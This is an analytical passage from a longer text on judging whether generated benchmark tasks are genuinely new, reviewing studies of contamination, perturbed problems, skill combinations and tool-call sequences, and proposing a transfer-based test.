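In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to move HumanEval and MBPP problems to new settings while keeping the algorithm. For example, a problem about splitting a string into words became one about finding keywords in social media posts. They then trained small models on leaked benchmark problems. The share of original problems that Llama-3.2-1B solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 22% to 82%. For the rewritten problems, the model got three different versions instead of three attempts, and the share fell from 17% to 13%.

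The rewritten problems are at step 1 or 2 by design, but the training did not transfer to them. The model had probably memorised solutions without learning how to find them. Similarly, training on exact copies of MBPP problems hardly helped Olmo 3 on unseen problems. Large models may have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points when frontier models attempted modified versions of familiar benchmark tasks, although some of the changes may have made the tasks harder.

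Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, trained ten models on benchmark questions and counted how many of their results changed on altered or newly generated versions:

resistance = 1 − (questions whose result changed / all questions)

A result changes if a model gets a question right before training and wrong afterwards, or the reverse. After three passes of training on MMLU, resistance was 0.852 for the original questions, 0.893 for generated questions that imitated their style but covered different concepts, and 0.965 for generated questions about related basic facts.

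These high resistance scores don't establish that the tasks are new. The researchers point out that replacing GSM8K with history questions would also give high resistance. They also didn't test unseen MMLU questions. Ordinary ones might have scored around 0.96 too, since learning one fact seldom teaches a model another. Resistance could also be high because the questions are easy, since a model that already answers them correctly has little room to change.

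### A transfer test for generators

These experiments suggest a fuller test for a claim of newness. It is a proposal, not an established method. A researcher would train a model on part of the benchmark and measure its gains on four sets:

- benchmark items held out from training
- the same held-out items, reworded in the generator's style and format
- the generated items
- human-written tasks of another type, in the same field and with the same answer format

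The training data should include several reworded versions of each benchmark item, with worked solutions, since exact copies encourage memorisation. If the claim is that the tasks are new relative to eight benchmarks, the model has to train on all eight, because the training set acts as the reference set.

Sets differ in how much a model can improve on them, so the researcher also trains separate copies of the model on other items of each kind. This gives the share of the possible gain that benchmark training achieves:

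share = gain from training on the benchmark / gain from training on the same kind of item

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Test items | Before training | After benchmark training | After training on the same kind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark items | 50% | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Reworded held-out items | 48% | 66% | 68% | 90% |
| Generated items | 40% | 55% | 60% | 75% |
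| Human-written tasks of another type | 45% | 49% | 65% | 20% |

The reworded items show how much transfer to expect from old problems in the generator's style, and the human-written tasks show how much to expect from an unrelated type. The generated items' position between the two is

(75 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 79%

so they behave much more like old problems than like a new type. If the score on generated items had risen only to 45%, their share would be 25% and their position (25 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 7%. That would be fairly strong support for the claim, at least for this model.

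An intermediate result, such as a position of 50%, could mean that half of the generated items are old and half are new, or that all of them are partly related to the benchmark. Sorting the items by solution method and measuring each group's gain would show which is closer to the truth.

The test needs large sets. With 200 generated items, the 15-point gain in the example has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the true share could easily be 50% or 100% rather than 75%. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. Training runs also vary, as the late drop in Olmo 3's clean run shows, so the researcher should repeat each one. Small models need a moderate amount of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues' runs on half a benchmark each took two to three hours on eight A100 chips.

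### When the test misleads

Transfer can come from a broad skill, such as careful arithmetic, or from a shared answer format. The human-written tasks correct for this only if they make similar demands. If the benchmark and the generated items both require a single number while the human-written tasks require a proof, gains from practice in giving numbers will look like evidence of a shared task type. The model also has to score well above chance on the human-written tasks before training, which Olmo 3 did not do on TrueDetective.

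A lack of transfer may only mean that the training failed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 88.4% on GSM8K before any further training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate worked solutions to the training problems, lowered its score to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised it to 91.7%. After the supervised training, the gain on held-out items would be negative and the shares would be meaningless. Even the reinforcement learning gain was only 3.3 points, so small errors would greatly change any ratio. The test works best with a model that has much room to improve on the benchmark.

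The model must also be able to learn from the generated items. *GDPevo* (2026), a paper on testing how agents learn from experience, notes that a lack of improvement between unrelated tasks doesn't show that an agent can't learn. Here the researcher hopes to find that the tasks are unrelated, but a lack of improvement could also mean that the model is too weak for the generated items or already knows their type from earlier training. In either case, the model would gain little even from training on the generated items themselves, and the fourth column of the table would show this.

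Differences in difficulty can also make generated items look new when they aren't. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* found that models trained on hard MATH problems did well on easier ones, while models trained on easy problems struggled with harder ones. A generator that only makes GSM8K problems longer could therefore seem to have written a new type. Matching the difficulty of the training and generated items reduces this risk. If training on the generated items transfers well to the benchmark, but training on the benchmark doesn't transfer well to the generated items, the generated items probably require the benchmark's methods plus something more.

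Even a careful result applies only to the model and training method used. In *TurtleAI* (2026), where models write programs to reproduce drawings, the same kind of fine-tuning noticeably improved two smaller models on an unfamiliar set of hand-drawn pictures but did little for the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics made performance outside mathematics more uneven than reinforcement learning did, with some skills falling below their starting level. A researcher should therefore run the test on at least two models, using both training methods on each. If the generated items look new for only one combination of model and method, the result most likely reflects something about that model or its training.

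## How the tasks were made

How a generator made its items is also evidence about their newness, and it is easier to get than the results of a training experiment. If a program can change only the names and numbers in a problem, almost all of its items will be at step 2 of the five-step scale, however many it makes. The method can therefore limit how new the items are, but it is much weaker evidence that they are new, because a generator allowed to write new types of task may still write old ones.

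### Changed wording and scenarios

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBench*, call their generated questions out-of-distribution, although the questions keep everything that matters to the solution. They started with 500 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and 198 science questions from GPQA. They used a language model to move each question to a new scenario, and further model calls to check that its core content was preserved. Three automatic "attacks" then produced three more versions of each question, with typos or irrelevant text. The four variants of each question give a total of 2,912 items.

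In one original problem, x and y are real numbers greater than 1 with log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10, and the solver must find xy. The new scenario makes x and y the growth rates of two plant species but keeps the same equation. The solver still rewrites it as x log_x(y) = 10 and 4y log_y(x) = 10, then multiplies the two so that the logarithms cancel, leaving 4xy = 100 and xy = 25. The attacks on this problem replace "There" with "Ix" or add a string of random characters at the end. All of these changes are at step 1, and a model that has memorised the answer 25 can still use it.

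The label is accurate if it means covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the answers stays the same. It doesn't mean the tasks are of a new type.

Scores on the variants were on average 24.9% lower than on the originals for the older AIME problems and 11.8% lower for those from 2024. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had already seen many of the older problems. But the scoring rule can lower scores by itself:

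score = ½ × (lowest of the three attack results + scenario result)

A model earns the first half of the score only if it solves all three attacked versions. If it solves each version of a problem with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is (p³ + p) / 2. For p = 0.8 this is 0.66, which is 18% below 0.8 even though the variants are no harder. The real effect is smaller if models solve some problems every time and others never. The 2024 comparison is also very noisy, since o1-preview's drop from 50.0% to 48.4% is half a question.

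### Templates with new values

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) is a well-known example of the template method. According to *MATH-Perturb*, the templates cover both the problems and their solution steps, and a program fills in new names and numbers. The baker problem could become "A [seller] sells [n] [goods] at $[p] each", with the answer n × p. Twenty pairs of sellers and goods, 50 quantities and 20 prices would give 20,000 items of the same type.

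*DOUBTBENCH* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2027) uses templates to test whether telling a model to doubt itself improves its answers. People wrote 33 task types, including updating a counter, ignoring a decoy command and working out family relations. A program draws hidden values, computes the answer and then writes the question. For example, a counter question might start at 4, add 3, subtract 5 and add 6, giving an answer of 8.

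The program produced 6,400 items in four sets of 1,600. Ahuja and colleagues state that each set uses new values for the same types, so none tests a model on an unfamiliar type. They also made 660 reworded versions, which they didn't count as additional tasks.

More items from the same templates hardly help a researcher who wants to know how models would do on other types. Suppose that accuracy averages 50% and varies between types with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the 33 types are a random sample of the types that matter, the standard error of the average with n items in total is

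√(0.20² / 33 + 0.21 / n)

where 0.21 is the remaining variance within types. This is 4.3 points for 330 items and 3.5 points for 6,400. It would still be 3.5 points with a million items, so only more types would reduce it much further.

Some of the 33 types may be new relative to GSM8K or MMLU. If so, the people who wrote the templates created the new types, and there are at most 33 such types, not 6,400.

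A template can produce more than step 2 variants if its parameters affect how the solver has to proceed. Sun and colleagues chose such parameters for OMEGA and gave each template a measure of complexity, such as the size of a grid or the number of operations. They trained models on problems below a complexity cutoff and tested them on problems above it. This lets them state exactly how the training and test problems differ, which is rarely possible when a language model writes the problems freely.

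### Changed conditions

For *MATH-Perturb*, 12 PhD students took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and edited each one in two ways. One edit kept the original solution method, and the other was meant to make that method fail. Both edits had to change the answer while changing as little of the text as possible.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups, and ten of them occupy consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can sit in any of the ten seats, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 choices work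 and the answer is 1/36.

The edits had very different effects on accuracy:

| Model | Original | Method kept | Method broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

A search by cosine similarity could barely distinguish edits that kept a problem's solution method, such as changing a number, from edits that made a different solution necessary. For each edited problem, the researchers ranked all 279 originals by similarity and took 1 divided by the rank of the true original. The average was 0.995 for edits that kept the method and 0.986 for those that broke it. A problem scores at most 0.5 if its true original isn't ranked first, so the true original came first for at least 97% of the problems in both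 groups.

The annotators deliberately made the hard versions harder, so the lower scores are weaker evidence of newness than the retrieval results are of similarity. Whether the old method still works is also a matter of judgement. In the round-table problem, someone could take the old answer of 1/12 and multiply it by the 1/3 chance that the person in the middle presents second, which adds one step to the original method.

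In another experiment, which comes closer to testing the method itself, models saw the original problem and its solution first. Nearly all did better on the edits that kept the method. On the hard edits, most improved by less than 5%, because the example helped with some problems and misled them on others. Of the 20 errors examined by hand for each model, *MATH-Perturb* attributes about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to using a remembered technique where it no longer applied.

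### Changed assumptions

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept each task's general procedure and changed an assumption behind it. They had models add numbers in base 9. To add 36 and 27, the solver first adds 6 and 7, which makes one nine with four left over, so it writes 4 and carries 1. The answer is 64, instead of the 63 it would be in base 10. They also gave models HumanEval problems in a fictional version of Python that numbers the elements of a list from 1 instead of 0.

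The models of the time did much worse on these variants across 11 tasks, and their accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. A simpler question, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20), tested whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did worse on the full task.

These tasks are between steps 2 and 3. Someone who knows how to carry at ten only has to notice the change and carry at nine instead. Wu and colleagues don't present the tasks as new to the world or even to the training data, and they acknowledge that some variants may be harder. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. A large drop in scores can therefore come from an unfamiliar setting, even when the tasks are designed to need the same procedure.

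### Random sets of skills

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) combines known skills in sets so large that few of the combinations are likely to have occurred in training. One task is to write at most two sentences about sewing that illustrate modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), a red herring and a metaphor. The full version had 101 language skills and 100 topics.

The number of ways to choose k skills from N is

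C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!)

Removing the 17 most common skills leaves 84, which form 84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 pairs and about 31 million sets of five. With 100 topics, that makes 3.1 billion possible prompts with five skills. This is fewer than the roughly 50 billion sentences in RedPajama, the public text collection that Yu and colleagues used for their estimates, so the argument has to account for how often the skills occur as well as how many combinations there are.

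If a skill appears in a share p_s of sentences, a topic in a share p_t, and all of them occur independently, a corpus of L sentences should contain a given combination about

p_s^k × p_t × L

times. The estimated upper limits are 1.44% for p_s and 0.22% for p_t.

| Skills per prompt | Possible sets of skills | Expected occurrences with a given topic | GPT-4 answers with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
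| 2 | 3,486 | 22,800 | 95% |
| 3 | 95,284 | 330 | 66% |
| 4 | 1.9 million | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 31 million | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 406 million | 0.001 | 8% |

At most 7% of the combinations of five skills should have appeared in the corpus. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, at least 5 percentage points of its 12% success rate must come from combinations it hadn't seen.

The result for five skills is fragile. GPT-4's training data are private, and if they were ten times as large as RedPajama, the 0.07 would become 0.7 and the argument would fail. The 12% also seems to come from only about five successes, since only about 39 of the 100 tested sets would contain no common skills. The result for six skills could withstand much larger errors of this kind. Both results assume that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. Texts that use many rhetorical devices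 at once, such as political speeches, would make large sets of skills more common than the formula predicts.

Even a sound count of possible combinations shows only that a combination is new. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose two eight-digit numbers, so a random pair has almost certainly never appeared together in training, but multiplying them is an old type of task. Yu and colleagues also use a single template, with slots for skills instead of numbers. Their preliminary results suggest that practice on such prompts can raise scores somewhat. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) can test whether such practice improves a general ability to combine skills. Models train on sets of up to three skills and then attempt larger sets, including sets made entirely of skills left out of the training. Improvement on those would mean that a model can learn to combine skills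 and reuse that ability with new ones.

*AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) applies random pairing to mathematics. Language models identified 114 skills in the MATH benchmark and wrote questions that each required two of these skills. People then checked and edited the questions to make a set of 210, called MATH². A model's score on MATH² was close to the square of its score on MATH. For example, GPT-4o scored 77.5% on MATH and 60.3% on MATH², and the square of 77.5% is 60.1%.

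The paper interprets this pattern as a sign that the questions require a nontrivial combination of two skills. But we would also expect the square if a model does two separate steps and has a 77.5% chance of getting each one right. Hosseini and colleagues used the same product rule for their chained GSM8K questions, and most models did worse than it predicted. The scores are evidence that the questions need both skills, but not that combining them adds any difficulty. For instance, an invented question that pairs geometry with prime numbers could ask for the perimeter of a rectangle whose area is 91 and whose sides are both prime numbers. The solver factors 91 into 7 × 13, then doubles their sum to get 40.

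### Sequences of tool calls

Combinations are easier to count in tasks for AI agents because the solution is a series of actions. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) worked with τ²-Bench, where an agent acts as a customer service representative for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent can call tools that search for flights, change bookings or issue refunds. TASTE starts with the tool calls and then writes the story, whereas task writers usually invent a story first and then work out which calls solve it.

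A simple statistical model proposes sequences one tool at a time, based on the two preceding tools. A language model judges whether each sequence could occur in a realistic situation, and the system keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences. The probability of the next tool is roughly proportional to

share in plausible sequences / share in implausible sequences

Suppose that after a lookup and a cancellation, the next call is a flight change in 2% of plausible sequences and 40% of implausible ones, and a compensation voucher in 30% of plausible sequences and 10% of implausible ones. The ratio of plausible to implausible is 0.05 for the flight change and 3 for the voucher, so the model proposes the voucher 60 times as often. In the airline domain, this training raised the share of plausible sequences from 6.7% with tools chosen at random to 86.7%.

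TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and keeps the most central sequence of each group. For each sequence kept, a language model writes a customer, a story and database records that fit it. An agent with partial hints checks that the task can be solved. Finally, a model makes the task harder by having the customer give vague or false information and by adding misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

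The new tasks cover more combinations of tools than the originals, but much of the increase comes from their length. In the airline domain, the number of different three-tool runs rose from 24 to 333. The average sequence also grew from 2.8 to 11.4 calls, so there were about six times as many runs to count. The share of runs that were distinct rose from 32% to 71%, which accounts for the remaining 2.2-fold increase. The average edit distance between two tasks rose from 3.76 to 8.42, but divided by the average number of calls, it fell from 1.3 to 0.7.

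Scores were much lower on the finished tasks. With one simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72% to 34% in the airline domain, from 88% to 44% in retail and from 90% to 55% in telecom. New combinations don't seem to be the main reason. Keren and colleagues also applied the method to AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate apps, and reported scores before and after the step that makes tasks harder:

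| Agent | Original AppWorld tasks | New sequences | New sequences, made harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

Agents did about as well or better on the new sequences until the hardening step. With only 24 original tasks, each run once, small differences mean little. The agents may also have had little planning to do if the instructions spelled out each action, as they did in the customer service tasks at this stage. An agent following such instructions only has to carry out familiar actions one after another, even if the sequence is new.

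### Whether a new combination is a new type

A combination is most plausibly a new type if its solution includes a step that neither part requires. The rectangle problem has no such step, but finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials does, because the solver has to apply an idea about whole numbers to polynomials. A prompt that asks for two skills can produce either kind of problem, so someone has to read the solutions to tell which kind it produced. A researcher could also show a model worked examples of both parts, much as *MATH-Perturb* did with original problems. If the examples enable a model to solve a combined problem it otherwise fails, the combination probably adds little beyond the two parts.

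The finished item may not contain the combination that the prompt asked for. When models wrote the questions for MATH², most early attempts were too similar to existing questions, wrong, or merely tedious. People changed 130 of the final 210 questions, though some changes only fixed typos. *AutoCode* found that models mostly recombined known frameworks. One of InfoSynth's crossovers kept little of its second seed except the wording. In one of the retail tasks from Keren and colleagues, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because they accidentally closed it. The sequence is unusual, but the repeated requests are padding. A useful check is whether someone who lacks one of the listed skills could still solve the item.

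The list of skills or tools also determines in advance which differences count. TASTE's edit distance treats replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights as a third of a full change. This weight is a design choice. Splitting each of 84 skills into two narrower ones would raise the number of pairs from 3,486 to 14,028 without changing any text. A generator that only combines arithmetic skills from GSM8K is unlikely to produce the weighing puzzle, because dividing the loaves into three groups isn't on the list.

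Expert problem setters interviewed for *AutoCode* said that they also work by recombination, and *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* notes that newly released exams for people resemble past ones. It would be unfair to reject generated items for something we accept in human-written exams. But this supports only the claim that the generated items are as new as those in another exam, and few people would say that next year's exam contains new types of task just because its questions combine topics differently. To support a stronger claim, a generator's makers could apply the same list of skills to a recent human-written benchmark and compare how many items in each set need a step that isn't on the list.
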